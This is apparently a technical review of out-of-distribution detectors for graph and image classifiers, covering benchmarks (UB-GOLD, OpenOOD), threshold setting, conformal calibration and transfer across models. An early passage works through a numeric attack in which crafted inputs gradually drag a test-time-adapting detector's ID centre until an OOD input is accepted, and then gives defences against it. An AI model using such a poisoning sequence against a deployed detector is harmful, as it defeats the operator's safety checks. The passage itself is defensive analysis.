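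The check fails when softmax confidence is misleading. When Lee and colleagues applied severe corruption to the ID images and mild corruption to the OOD images, DART's AUROC fell to 0.29%, meaning it separated the two groups almost perfectly but reversed their labels. Lee and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because both kinds of image usually come from the same camera, but it might happen in a system that combines a dirty camera with a clean one.

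The order in which inputs arrive can change the detector's decisions. Suppose DART's one-at-a-time version uses a single feature, with an ID centre at 0, an OOD centre at 10 and $\alpha = 0.8$, and accepts any input nearer the ID centre. If an input at 4.5 arrives first, the ID centre moves to 0.9 and the midpoint between the centres moves to 5.45, so the detector then accepts an input at 5.2. If the input at 5.2 arrives first, it is beyond the original midpoint of 5, so the detector flags it. An operator can measure this effect by replaying a day's inputs in several random orders and counting how many decisions change.

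Someone who knows the update rule could exploit it. In the same example, an input at 8 is clearly on the OOD side. An attacker could send 4.9, then 5.4, 5.9, 6.3, 6.6, 7.0, 7.3, 7.5 and 7.8. Each is just on the ID side of the midpoint when it arrives, so each moves the ID centre further toward the OOD side. After these nine inputs the ID centre is at 6.06, and the detector accepts 8. The attack would be harder in practice because real features have many dimensions and an attacker may not see them. The experiments with GOODAT, BaCa and DART did not include inputs chosen to mislead the detector, so their results are not evidence that these methods resist such an attack.

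To guard against bad updates, the operator can limit how far a centre may move in a day, save earlier versions of the detector to restore, and stop any one user from supplying most of a batch. The operator can also keep a small set of known ID inputs and score them regularly without letting them update the detector. If their scores start to rise, the detector has probably drifted. This check requires some trusted ID data, which the operator may have chosen test-time learning to avoid needing.

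## Comparing candidates fairly and setting the threshold

Most of the results so far come from each detector's developers, who chose the datasets, networks and competing detectors. An operator choosing between the three routes needs a common test. *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* provides one for graphs, a benchmark called UB-GOLD that runs 18 detectors on 35 datasets and includes all three routes.

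### All three routes on the same graphs

In four of the datasets, the OOD graphs are molecules with unusual biological activity. Eleven hold out one class, and ten are the pairs of collections used to test GOOD-D and GOODAT. The last ten split a single collection of molecules by size, by scaffold (the core structure) or by the protein they were tested against.

The table gives mean AUROC for six of the detectors. SIGNET and OCGTL are trained detectors, like GOOD-D, though their developers designed them for anomaly detection. WL-SVM counts small patterns of linked nodes in each graph and draws a boundary around the counts typical of ID graphs, without using a neural network.

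| Detector | Route | First 25 datasets | Ten splits of one collection | All 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNET | Trained detector | 77% | 74% | 75.86% |
| OCGTL | Trained detector | 71% | 79% | 73.14% |
| GOOD-D | Trained detector | 75% | 60% | 71.05% |
| GOODAT | Test-time learning | 70% | 43% | 61.91% |
| AAGOD | Data modification | 66% | 50% | 61.54% |
| WL-SVM | Pattern counts, no network | 53% | 68% | 57.56% |

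The best trained detectors lead by about ten points or more overall, but results depend heavily on the type of data. GOODAT's results on the first 25 datasets are close to those in its own paper. Its low overall average comes from the ten splits, which that paper didn't include. About 80% of SIGNET's lead over GOOD-D comes from the same ten splits.

One of the ten datasets contains molecules screened against HIV, split by size. GOODAT's AUROC there was 29.21%, well below chance, compared with 74.12% for GOOD-D. GOODAT was one of 12 detectors, out of 18, that scored below 50% on this dataset. GOOD-D isn't reliable when size changes either. On IC50, another dataset split by size, it scored 50.7%, while WL-SVM scored 90.8% and OCGTL 97.4%.

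No detector came first on more than 12 of the 35 datasets. A separate test on four datasets compared near-OOD graphs, mostly from an unseen class, with far-OOD graphs, mostly from another collection. From far-OOD to near-OOD graphs, mean AUROC fell from 84% to 72% for GOOD-D, from 74% to 62% for GOODAT and from 71% to 63% for AAGOD, but only from 85% to 83% for SIGNET.

UB-GOLD also measured how long each detector took to reach its best result. Single-system detectors, which train or adapt a GNN as a whole, were mostly faster than two-step detectors, which compute features and then fit a separate outlier detector. GOOD-D and GraphDE were exceptions. The isolation forest, an outlier detector built from many random decision trees, caused much of the delay in the two-step methods. The single-system methods also used much less memory on COLLAB, a set of scientific collaboration networks. Methods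 based on pattern counts needed no GPU but used the CPU heavily.

These measurements suggest that GOOD-D needs some extra time to achieve its accuracy. However, time to the best result doesn't separate fitting from scoring, and the cost formula in the second section needs a time for each.

### What tuning on the test set does to a ranking

UB-GOLD's figures are upper bounds that show what a detector can achieve with ideal settings. For each detector and dataset, the researchers tried random settings for 20 tries or one day, whichever came first, and kept those with the best results on the test set. An operator has no labelled test set to use for this search.

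It can also distort the ranking, because a detector with more configurations to try is more likely to get a high score by chance. Suppose all of a detector's configurations are equally good, and chance makes their measured AUROCs vary independently with a standard deviation of two points. The best of three configurations will look about 1.7 points better than it is, and the best of 20 will look about 3.7 points better. In UB-GOLD, besides general hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the number of layers, AAGOD has one hyperparameter of its own with three possible values, while SIGNET's own hyperparameters have 18 combinations. This difference probably doesn't explain a gap of 14 points between the two detectors, but chance could easily explain the 0.4 points between GOODAT and AAGOD.

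The reported error bars understate the uncertainty because they leave out the error from using small test sets. On BZR, GOOD-D's AUROC was 73.28% with a standard deviation of 0.10 points over five runs. That standard deviation measures how much the result varies across random seeds on the same test set. The test set has only 17 ID and 64 OOD graphs, and the error from drawing such a small sample is about six points by a standard approximation.

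Two of the three routes, AAGOD and GOODAT, also depend on a pretrained network. The researchers report that both work well with good pretrained weights and noticeably worse when they have to retrain without them. The comparison is therefore between complete systems, including any pretrained network, and an operator with an excellent GNN might see a smaller gap.

### Images at small and large scale

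For images, the closest equivalent is *OpenOOD v1.5*, in which Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods. They handled tuning more carefully, with separate ID images for training, validation and testing, and OOD images split the same way so that no OOD class appears in more than one split. For CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 ID images for tuning, along with 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that are absent from the test. For ImageNet-1K, they used 5,000 ID images and 1,763 OOD images.

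These precautions came partly from experience. In the first version of OpenOOD, the outliers used for training shared classes with the test outliers, which made the task ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with CIFAR's classes. Otherwise, the test would have penalized detectors for correctly accepting those images.

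The table shows the best AUROC in each group of methods, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second. The two figures in a cell can come from different methods.

| ID data | Post-hoc scores | Training without outliers | Training with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6 / 93.5% | 92.7 / 96.7% | 94.8 / 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1 / 82.9% | 80.9 / 88.4% | 88.3 / 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.7 / 93.9% | 82.7 / 94.5% | 84.8 / 89.0% |
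| ImageNet-1K | 78.2 / 95.7% | 76.5 / 92.2% | Not tested |

Training helps on the two CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet-1K the best post-hoc score outperforms the training methods on both kinds of OOD image. The ranking of the post-hoc scores also changes, with ASH near the bottom on CIFAR-10 and at the top on ImageNet-1K. CIFAR rankings are therefore of little use to an operator with a large classifier.

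Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods are more effective at large scale, but this result is partly due to their limited compute. They didn't have enough to run three of the training methods, including VOS and NPOS, on ImageNet-1K, and NPOS had been the best method on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200. Where a training method had no official ImageNet-1K model, they fine-tuned an ordinary model for 30 epochs. They also left out training with outliers because they couldn't easily find outliers that didn't overlap with the test data.

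In later results on the same benchmark, SONA, which fine-tunes the classifier on edited ID images, beat ASH by seven points on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, though ASH stayed slightly ahead on far-OOD images. Training and post-hoc scoring can also be combined. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ASH rose to 82.2% on near-OOD images when the classifier had been trained with the augmentation method AugMix.

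Accuracy and running time can also affect which method to choose. Most of the training methods lowered classification accuracy by less than a percentage point, but UDG lowered it from 86.4% to 68.1% on ImageNet-200. Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on batches of 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. Softmax confidence and ReAct added little time to the ordinary forward pass, while some methods, including ASH and nearest neighbours, could increase inference time by orders of magnitude. These times depend partly on the code, so an operator should repeat the measurement before rejecting ASH as too slow.

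### Rules for a fair trial

Published benchmarks can narrow the list of candidates, but the operator should choose between them by testing on their own model and data. Every detector that uses the working model should start from the same copy of it. A trained detector such as GOOD-D can use its own network, but that network's training time should count against the detector. If a method fine-tunes the classifier, the operator should also measure the classifier's accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

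Which methods to compare depends on whether the operator can obtain the training data. An operator who can't needs to know which method works best without it, so that trial should exclude GOOD-D. An operator who could obtain the data, perhaps by paying for it, can compare GOODAT with GOOD-D to estimate how much the data would improve detection.

The tuning data should be the same for every method. If no OOD examples are available, every method should use default settings or settings chosen from ID data alone. If some are available, the test must not include the OOD sets used for tuning, and its OOD sets should preferably differ from them in kind. Otherwise the comparison will favour methods with many settings.

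Suppose a chemistry company has 3,000 ID molecules that its model never trained on and three collections of OOD molecules: one with new scaffolds, one with larger molecules and one with molecules for a different target. The company can use 1,000 ID molecules for tuning, 1,000 for setting the threshold and 1,000 for testing. It then tunes every detector on one OOD collection and tests it on the other two, repeating this until each collection has been used for tuning. Each detector gets six test results, and the worst is as important as the average because an average can hide a poor result. GOODAT, for example, averaged 61.91% on UB-GOLD but scored 27.78% on one of the size splits.

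The compute budget should cover all the work on a method, including failed runs. A limit of ten GPU-hours might allow 80 attempts with a small data-modification method and two with a large trained detector. Giving each method the same number of attempts would instead show how good the methods are when compute is not limited. The trial should also record how much compute each method uses per query.

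The results of test-time learning methods can depend on the share of OOD inputs, which ranges from 4% to 79% across UB-GOLD's test sets. For such methods, the trial should use both the share the operator expects and a much lower one, and present the inputs in the order they would arrive in.

Very simple baselines are also worth including. Cai and colleagues tested eight detectors on synthetic graphs with 1,200 nodes, three known classes and 16 features per node. When the OOD nodes came from new classes, the best detector reached an AUROC of 63.6%. A simple formula that ignored the links reached about 80%. It fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each class's raw features and measured how unlikely a node was under those distributions. The formula had an advantage because the synthetic classes were themselves bell-shaped. Still, the data contained information that the trained networks failed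 to use, and an operator who tested only neural detectors would not discover this.

When two candidates have similar AUROCs, the operator can draw a random sample of the test inputs with replacement, compute the difference between the two AUROCs on that sample, and repeat this a thousand times. If the sign of the difference changes in many of the samples, the trial hasn't shown which detector is better, and the operator might as well choose the one that takes less compute.

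### Setting the threshold from ordinary inputs

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working detector needs one. The usual procedure is to score a held-out set of ID inputs and set the threshold so that the highest 5% of scores fall above it. With 1,000 held-out inputs sorted from lowest to highest score, the threshold lies just above the 950th score. About 95% of future ID inputs should then pass if they come from the same population.

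The inputs must be held out because a model usually scores its own training examples as more typical than new ones. If 5% of the training examples exceed a threshold, perhaps 12% of new ID inputs will. The threshold also needs its own data, because choosing the detector that happens to work best on some inputs and then setting the threshold on the same inputs tends to make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is.

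The size of the held-out set determines how accurate the threshold is. With $n$ inputs and a target of accepting 95%, the standard deviation of the true acceptance rate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{n}}$$

If an operator sets the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate using only 100 in-distribution inputs, the actual rate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so it might easily be 3% or 8%. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error falls to 0.7 percentage points.

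OOD inputs in the held-out set raise the threshold. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 inputs are OOD and have the highest scores. They take up 20 of the 50 places above the threshold, so only 30 of the 980 ID inputs, or 3.1%, lie above it. The detector will give fewer false alarms than intended and miss more OOD inputs. OOD inputs in the training set are also a problem. In UB-GOLD, moving some of the OOD graphs into the training set generally lowered AUROC, though GLADC's hardly changed.

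Accepting 95% of ID inputs is only a convention. If a service receives 10,000 inputs a day and its staff can review 200 of them, a 5% false-alarm rate would give them about 500 ID inputs to review. To stay within the limit, the service would have to accept at least 98% of ID inputs, and slightly more to leave room for real OOD ones.

A respectable AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful detector at any of these thresholds. In Cai and colleagues' synthetic test, GPN, a trained detector that estimates the density of each class, reached an AUROC of 61.1% on new classes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ID nodes, it also accepted 91.6% of the OOD nodes, compared with 95% for a detector that flagged nodes at random.

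Someone with no ID data can't set a threshold in this way. GOODAT can still rank a batch of graphs from least to most suspicious, but the ranking doesn't show where to put the threshold. Flagging the most suspicious 5% fixes the number of flagged graphs but doesn't control the errors. If the batch has no OOD graphs, every flagged graph is a false positive. If 20% of the batch is OOD, the detector misses at least three-quarters of the OOD graphs.

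A gap in the scores isn't enough to identify OOD graphs. Suppose five graphs score 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0. The last could be OOD, or it could be an unusual ID graph of a kind that makes up a fifth of normal traffic. More unlabelled scores wouldn't distinguish these cases without some assumption about how ID scores are distributed.

The operator can ask an expert to identify a few hundred recent inputs that are definitely in-distribution (ID), including unusual ones. This is much less work than collecting a training set. But even a method that needs no training data can rarely do without ID data, which weakens the claim that it works anywhere.

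### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns the same held-out scores into a formal limit on false alarms. It compares a new input's score $S(x)$ with the scores of $n$ held-out ID inputs and computes a p-value:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out scores at or above } S(x)}{n+1}$$

The detector flags an input $x$ if $p(x) \leq \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable false-alarm rate. If two of 99 held-out inputs score at least as high as a new graph, the graph's p-value is 3/100, so the detector flags it at $\alpha = 0.05$.

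The limit holds because, if the new input is ID and comes from the same population as the held-out inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. With 99 held-out inputs, it has a 5% chance of being among the top five of 100, the only places with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Ties can only lower this chance. The argument doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve, and it holds for small samples. But with fewer than 19 held-out inputs, the p-value is always above 0.05, so the detector would never flag anything at that level.

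CGOD, which Cai and colleagues describe in their survey, applies this to graphs. It starts from a trained detector and splits the available ID graphs into two sets. It uses the first set to learn ways to alter a graph's feature vector so that the altered versions differ from each other but receive similar scores. CGOD scores several altered versions of each graph and combines the results. It uses the second set only to compute p-values. If it calibrated on the same graphs it used to learn the alterations, their scores might be unusually low, and new ID graphs would trigger too many alarms.

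The guarantee limits only the average false-alarm rate over the ID population, so particular groups can have much higher rates. If 90% of ID molecules belong to a common type with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the rest belong to a rare type with a rate of 32%, the average is still 5%. An operator can calibrate a threshold for each type separately, but this requires enough held-out examples of the rare type.

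The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the detector catches OOD inputs. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it and flag about 5% of OOD inputs too. Conformal calibration limits false alarms on in-distribution inputs, but the share of OOD inputs missed depends on the quality of the score.

Adaptation can void the guarantee because the scores compared by the p-value must come from the same function. BaCa, for example, updates its dictionaries of reference graphs as new batches arrive. Cai and colleagues point out that this changes the score function even though the GNN stays frozen. Suppose the held-out scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which puts the threshold at 0.95. If later updates raise all ID scores by 0.05, they will range from 0.05 to 1.05, and the false-alarm rate will double from 5% to 10% even though the inputs haven't changed.

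Rescoring the held-out graphs with the updated detector removes this error. But the held-out and test scores still aren't comparable if the detector learns from a test graph before scoring it, because a graph that has just been added to a dictionary may look unusually similar to the dictionary's contents, and the held-out graphs were never added.

A safer procedure is to freeze the detector at the start of each batch, rescore the held-out graphs, compute p-values for the new batch and only then update. The held-out graphs must never influence the updates. With 500 held-out graphs and batches of 200, this adds 2.5 scorings per input, which could greatly slow a method that runs gradient descent on every graph. The guarantee also assumes that new ID inputs still resemble the held-out ones. If the company starts making larger molecules that it considers ordinary, it must collect new held-out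 examples, even if the detector never adapts.

### Why most alarms can be false

When OOD inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be wrong even if it meets its target false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector flags 5% of ID inputs and 60% of OOD inputs. It then flags 495 ID inputs and 60 OOD inputs, so only 11% of its 555 alarms are correct.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are right is

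$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)a}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $t$ is the share of OOD inputs caught and $a$ is the share of ID inputs flagged. If half of the inputs were OOD, as in many benchmarks, the same detector would be right in 92% of its alarms.

When OOD inputs are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate raises the share of correct alarms much more than catching more OOD inputs does. Catching all 100 OOD inputs in the example would raise that share only to 17%. For half of the alarms to be correct while catching 60 OOD inputs, the detector could flag only 60 ID inputs, so it would have to accept 99.4% of all ID inputs. A score that catches 60% of OOD inputs at the 95% threshold will usually catch fewer at a threshold that accepts more ID inputs, so the operator should measure both error rates again at the threshold they will use.

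Whether 11% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a chemist has to spend an hour on each flagged molecule, 495 wasted hours are hard to justify. If the system asks a user to take another photograph, the false alarms may be a minor nuisance. In either case, the detector lowers the share of OOD inputs from 1% before filtering to 0.42% after it (40 of the 9,445 accepted inputs).

The number of alarms is a poor guide to how many OOD inputs are arriving. With no OOD inputs, the detector in the example would raise about 500 alarms per 10,000 inputs, compared with 555 when 1% are OOD. The total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 22, so a single day's count can't reliably distinguish the two cases. Reviewing a random sample of the alarms gives a better estimate.

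The same effect complicates another common benchmark metric, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and random scores have an AUPR about equal to the OOD share of the test set. In UB-GOLD, GOOD-D's AUPR was 82.1% on COX2 and 8.9% on HSE, a set of molecules tested for effects on cellular stress. These values are hard to compare because 78% of the COX2 test graphs were OOD, compared with 4% for HSE. GOOD-D's AUROC was higher on HSE (68.7%) than on COX2 (63.2%).

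## Testing whether a method carries over to other models and shifts

A fair comparison shows which detector works best on one classifier, but a team may later replace that classifier with a more accurate version or another architecture. A post-hoc score will still run on the new model without retraining, though it may no longer detect OOD inputs well. Several studies have tested whether detectors still work when the training recipe, the architecture or the kind of shift changes.

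### Fifty-six versions of the same network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 56 ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s that differ only in their training recipe. The recipes include the original one, adversarial training at various strengths, many kinds of data augmentation, self-supervised pre-training, and newer recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy. The paper tests 21 post-hoc scores on each model with eight OOD datasets, which range from near-OOD objects to handwritten digits and simple synthetic images.

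The models' AUROC, averaged over all scores and datasets, ranged from 70.6% to 89.7% depending on the recipe. The table shows six of the models.

| Training recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| TorchVision, second recipe | 80.9% | 74.3% |
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 70.6% |

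The first three models are almost equally accurate, but their mean AUROCs differ by more than five points. Among models less accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.2%), most of which were adversarially trained, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate models, it tended to fall, but only weakly (−0.08). An accurate model isn't necessarily bad for detection, since a model trained with one recipe reached 79.9% accuracy and a mean AUROC of 86.7%.

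In these experiments, the type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, the particular pairing of model and score explained 21%, and the choice of score alone explained only 7%. A ranking of scores averaged over many models is therefore a weak guide to the best score for any one model.

ReAct, for example, carries over poorly to models trained with newer recipes. Its FPR95 was 16.8% on the original ResNet-50, but rose to 40.5% with mixup, 58.5% with CutMix and 88.6% with the second TorchVision recipe. The newer recipes compress the features and push many activations towards zero, so the difference in activations that ReAct relies on largely disappears.

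SCALE, another method that reshapes activations, had the best average rank (5.2 out of 21), but its results varied widely between recipes. GRAM checks whether correlations between features in several layers stay within the ranges found on the training data. Its average rank was 6.5, but its results were more consistent. Its AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower on the other models than on the original one.

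*One Model, Many Behaviors* recommends GRAM, nearest neighbours or the relative Mahalanobis score for models with heavily modified training. All three need training data or statistics computed from it. Someone who has only the model therefore can't use the scores that carry over best between training recipes, even though they most need a method that works without retraining.

The test conditions also favored the scores, because the experimenters retuned each score's settings for every model using validation images that included OOD examples. ReAct still failed on the newer recipes, and it might do even worse if an operator copied its old settings to a new model.

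### Tracing the loss to label smoothing and mixup

In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) investigated why TorchVision's models performed poorly. TorchVision, a software library, offers two sets of trained weights for many networks. For ResNet-50, the second set raises accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9% but lowers the AUROC of the largest-logit score from 83.0% to 72.8%.

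The second recipe adds several techniques at once, so Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-200 with one technique at a time. Erasing random patches, transforming the images, training for longer, changing the weight decay and averaging the weights had little effect. Label smoothing and mixup caused most of the drop in detection performance.

Both techniques change the labels. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to about 90% and spreads the rest over all the classes. Mixup blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportions.

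A gradient step directly on the logits changes each logit $f_k$ in proportion to $y_k - p_k$, where $y_k$ is the target for class $k$ and $p_k$ is the predicted probability. Suppose a network with 200 classes gives the correct class a probability of 95%. With an ordinary label, the target is 1 and the difference is $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$, so the top logit keeps rising. With label smoothing, the target is 0.9005 and the difference is −0.0495, so the top logit falls.

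Xiong and colleagues found that the top logits of ID images shrank by a larger fraction than those of OOD images. This can harm detection by changing how the images rank, whereas lowering every input's top logit by the same amount would not. For example, if an ID image's top logit falls by 40%, from 10 to 6, and an OOD image's falls by 10%, from 7 to 6.3, the OOD image now ranks as more familiar.

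The nearest-neighbours score, which uses features, changed by about one point at most. This suggested a repair that needs little computation, called AugDelete. It runs the training images through the frozen network once, stores their features, and fits a new final layer to them with ordinary labels. The table shows AUROC for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. NNGuide combines energy with an input's similarity to its nearest training examples.

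| Score | First weights | Second weights | Second weights with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 83.0% | 72.8% | 83.1% |
| ASH | 84.0% | 53.5% | 81.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| NNGuide | 86.7% | 65.8% | 77.5% |

ASH, the best of the compared scores on ImageNet-1K in *OpenOOD v1.5*, was barely better than chance with the second weights. AugDelete restored most of ASH's performance, but only a little over half of what NNGuide had lost, because NNGuide also depends on the features. The largest-logit score's AUROC recovered, but its FPR95 was still 63.1%, compared with 53.0% for the first weights, so an operator with a strict threshold would still be worse off.

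AugDelete lowered accuracy slightly, from 80.9% to 80.3%. An operator could avoid this by keeping the original final layer for predictions and using the new one only for the OOD score. Xiong and colleagues got most of the improvement with 10% of the training images and all of it with 20% to 30%. The repair therefore takes little compute, but it requires labelled ID data and access to the features.

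Their other remedy, AugRevise, trains the whole network from scratch. It drops label smoothing but keeps mixup, using the blended images as stand-ins for OOD inputs as well as ordinary training examples. An extra loss pushes the logits of a blend below those of the original image. If $\lambda$ is the share of the second image in the blend, this loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\sum_k e^{f_k(\text{blend})}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(\text{original})}} = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$$

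For an equal blend, the ratio is one half, so the blend's energy is 0.69 higher than the original's. Xiong and colleagues describe the target as a ratio between the largest logits, but the formula sets a ratio between exponentials, which is a much weaker requirement. AugRevise ends by applying AugDelete to the final layer.

On ImageNet-1K, AugRevise reached an AUROC of 84.8% with the largest-logit score, less than two points above both the first TorchVision weights and AugDelete. The improvement over AugDelete was larger in FPR95, which fell from 63.1% to 49.1%. But AugRevise took 100 passes through the training data, and its accuracy of 77.7% was about three points below that of the second TorchVision weights. For someone who already has an accurate model, AugDelete is the obvious one to try first.

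### Convolutional networks and transformers

Comparing architectures is harder because the training usually changes too. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, with a vision transformer fine-tuned after large-scale pre-training. The ID datasets contained small images in 10 to 200 classes. One of the main measures, AUGRC, is the chance that a system accepts an input and gets it wrong, averaged over all thresholds.

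On VGG-13, energy, the largest logit and NNGuide did well on the OOD images most similar to the ID data, while NNGuide, fDBD and CTM did best on less similar images. fDBD uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, and CTM compares an input's features with those typical of each class. CTM lost much of its advantage on the transformer. The consistently strong scores on that model were GradNorm, which uses the size of the gradients, and a score based on how poorly the main patterns in the training features reconstruct the input's features.

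The ranking on the transformer is uncertain, because the paper rates scores based on class probabilities more highly in its conclusion than in its abstract. The study also can't show whether the architecture or the pre-training caused the differences. Still, GradNorm was one of the weaker scores on the 56 ResNets, so its success on the transformer is further evidence that how well a score works depends on the model.

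In an earlier study of 45 classifiers, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) similarly found that some scores almost failed on one model and were the best on another. They argue that the choice of model should count as part of a detection method, and that researchers shouldn't call a score universal without considering the model.

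An addition to a detection score can help on most networks but be unreliable on one family of architectures. The method in *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) tracks how an image's features change from layer to layer and adds this evidence to an existing distance score. It lowered FPR95 in 84% of 340 tests on convolutional networks and 81% of 280 tests on plain vision transformers, but in only 59% of 80 tests on hierarchical transformers such as Swin. These counts don't show how large the gains and losses were, but the lower success rate on hierarchical transformers is a reason to test the addition on a Swin network before using it there.

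### Changing the shift while keeping the graph

A detector also has to cope with different kinds of shift. This is hard to test on natural datasets because a new collection of graphs usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. Cai and colleagues instead used their synthetic graphs, in which they could change one property at a time. They tested eight detectors on three types of graph: one where linked nodes mostly shared a class, one where they mostly didn't, and one where class made no difference to the links.

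The feature shift rotated part of each OOD node's feature vector by up to 45 degrees. The rotated part carried no information about the class, so the correct classification stayed equally clear. The structural shift rewired the links according to a hidden property of the nodes, without changing how many links each node had or how many links joined each pair of classes. With the strongest version of each shift, and with both together, every detector's mean AUROC was between 48.9% and 51.5%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID nodes, the detectors also accepted about 94% to 96% of OOD nodes.

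On new classes, the detectors' AUROCs ranged from 45.1% to 63.6%, compared with about 80% for the simple density score described earlier. This score is close to a squared Mahalanobis distance. With 16 features, that distance averages about 16 for ID nodes, with a standard deviation between 5 and 6. By a rough calculation, the strongest new-class shift adds 9 to the average, while the strongest rotation adds only about 1, which is why the density score did much worse on the feature shift. It was near chance on the structural shift because rewiring left the features unchanged.

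Graph information didn't necessarily help either. GNNSafe averages energy scores over neighbours, and when the links were unrelated to class, this lowered the AUROC on new classes from 59.9% to 57.5%. Cai and colleagues had chosen the OOD nodes at random, which scattered them among ID nodes, where averaging tends to hide them. A second simple score, based on unusual agreement between a node and its neighbours, also stayed near chance on the structural shift.

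These shifts are a harder test than most natural ones because Cai and colleagues designed them to leave the usual cues unchanged. Missing the feature shift may not matter to someone who only wants correct classifications, but it would matter to an operator trying to notice a faulty sensor. In either case, success at detecting new classes is poor evidence that a detector will notice a change in features or links.

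### When detection can be learned at all

Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can solve all these problems from in-distribution examples alone without assumptions about the data.

In their setting, an algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S_n$ of $n$ labelled ID examples. It must choose a function from a fixed family $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the networks of a given size. The function assigns each input either to a known class or to one extra class for OOD inputs. A "domain" $D$ consists of an ID population, an OOD population and the share of test inputs that are OOD. If $R_D(h)$ is the average loss of function $h$ on domain $D$, detection is learnable over a set of domains when some algorithm satisfies

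$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_D(A(S_n))\big] - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h) \leq \epsilon(n)$$

for every domain in the set, with an $\epsilon(n)$ that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In plain words, enough ID data must bring the algorithm close to the best function in the family, whichever domain it faces.

If the set contains every possible domain, detection isn't learnable for any family that offers a real choice about which inputs to reject. The easiest reason to understand is that the ID and OOD populations can overlap. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs between 1 and 3. The best detector accepts everything between 1 and 2 if 10% of test inputs are OOD, and rejects everything in that range if 90% are, with a 5% error rate in both cases. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't use them to choose between these detectors. Its expected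 error rate is therefore at least 25% in one of the two cases, however much ID data it has.

AUROC avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs, but a deployed detector still has to accept or reject each input.

Detection can be unlearnable even when the ID and OOD populations never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this, under a mild technical condition, for families of limited complexity whose members can accept infinitely many inputs. Fixed-size neural networks with continuous inputs are an example. Any finite sample leaves gaps, which might contain OOD inputs or ID inputs that haven't appeared yet. The algorithm can't determine which from the ID sample alone, so it needs some assumption about the gaps.

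They also found conditions under which detection is learnable:

- There are finitely many possible inputs, the two populations don't overlap, and the family can represent essentially any division of inputs into ID and OOD. With enough data, the algorithm can memorise the common ID inputs and reject everything else. Digital images technically meet the first requirement, but a CIFAR-10 image has $256^{3072}$ possible values, so memorising them is hopeless.
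- The ID population is one of a finite number of possibilities, and for each one, a single function is close to the best on both the ID data and every OOD population that might accompany it.
- The ID and OOD populations together cover a known region without leaving any part too sparse or too crowded, and a family of limited complexity contains a perfect detector for every case. Roughly speaking, the algorithm can then look for a detector that accepts the training examples and as little else as possible.

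The last condition resembles the one that the guarantee for the nearest-neighbours score relies on. Detection can still work on real data, but a detector's success depends on some assumption about the OOD inputs, even if its developers never state one. A change in the kind of shift can break that assumption.

### Whether a classifier measures the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on ID classes is the wrong basis for a detector. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual and confidence scores measure whether its label is uncertain, but neither measures whether the input came from a different population. A classifier can be uncertain about an ordinary photograph, and in their example, a cat-and-dog classifier confidently labels an airplane.

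Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features contain by training a linear "oracle" to separate the features of ID and OOD images, using labels that a real detector wouldn't have. They tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and the oracle couldn't clearly separate the harder OOD datasets from the ID data. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But an error that remains even with OOD labels is a serious problem for detectors that don't have them.

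Sometimes the features contained the necessary information, but the detector couldn't identify it. Li and colleagues used the OOD data to choose the most useful directions in feature space, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. An operator who doesn't know what OOD data will arrive can't choose these directions in advance, which is what Fang and colleagues' result means in practice.

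*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a similar gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on other data. It also reports that the OOD set of one widely used benchmark included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, so some apparent detector failures may be errors in the benchmark.

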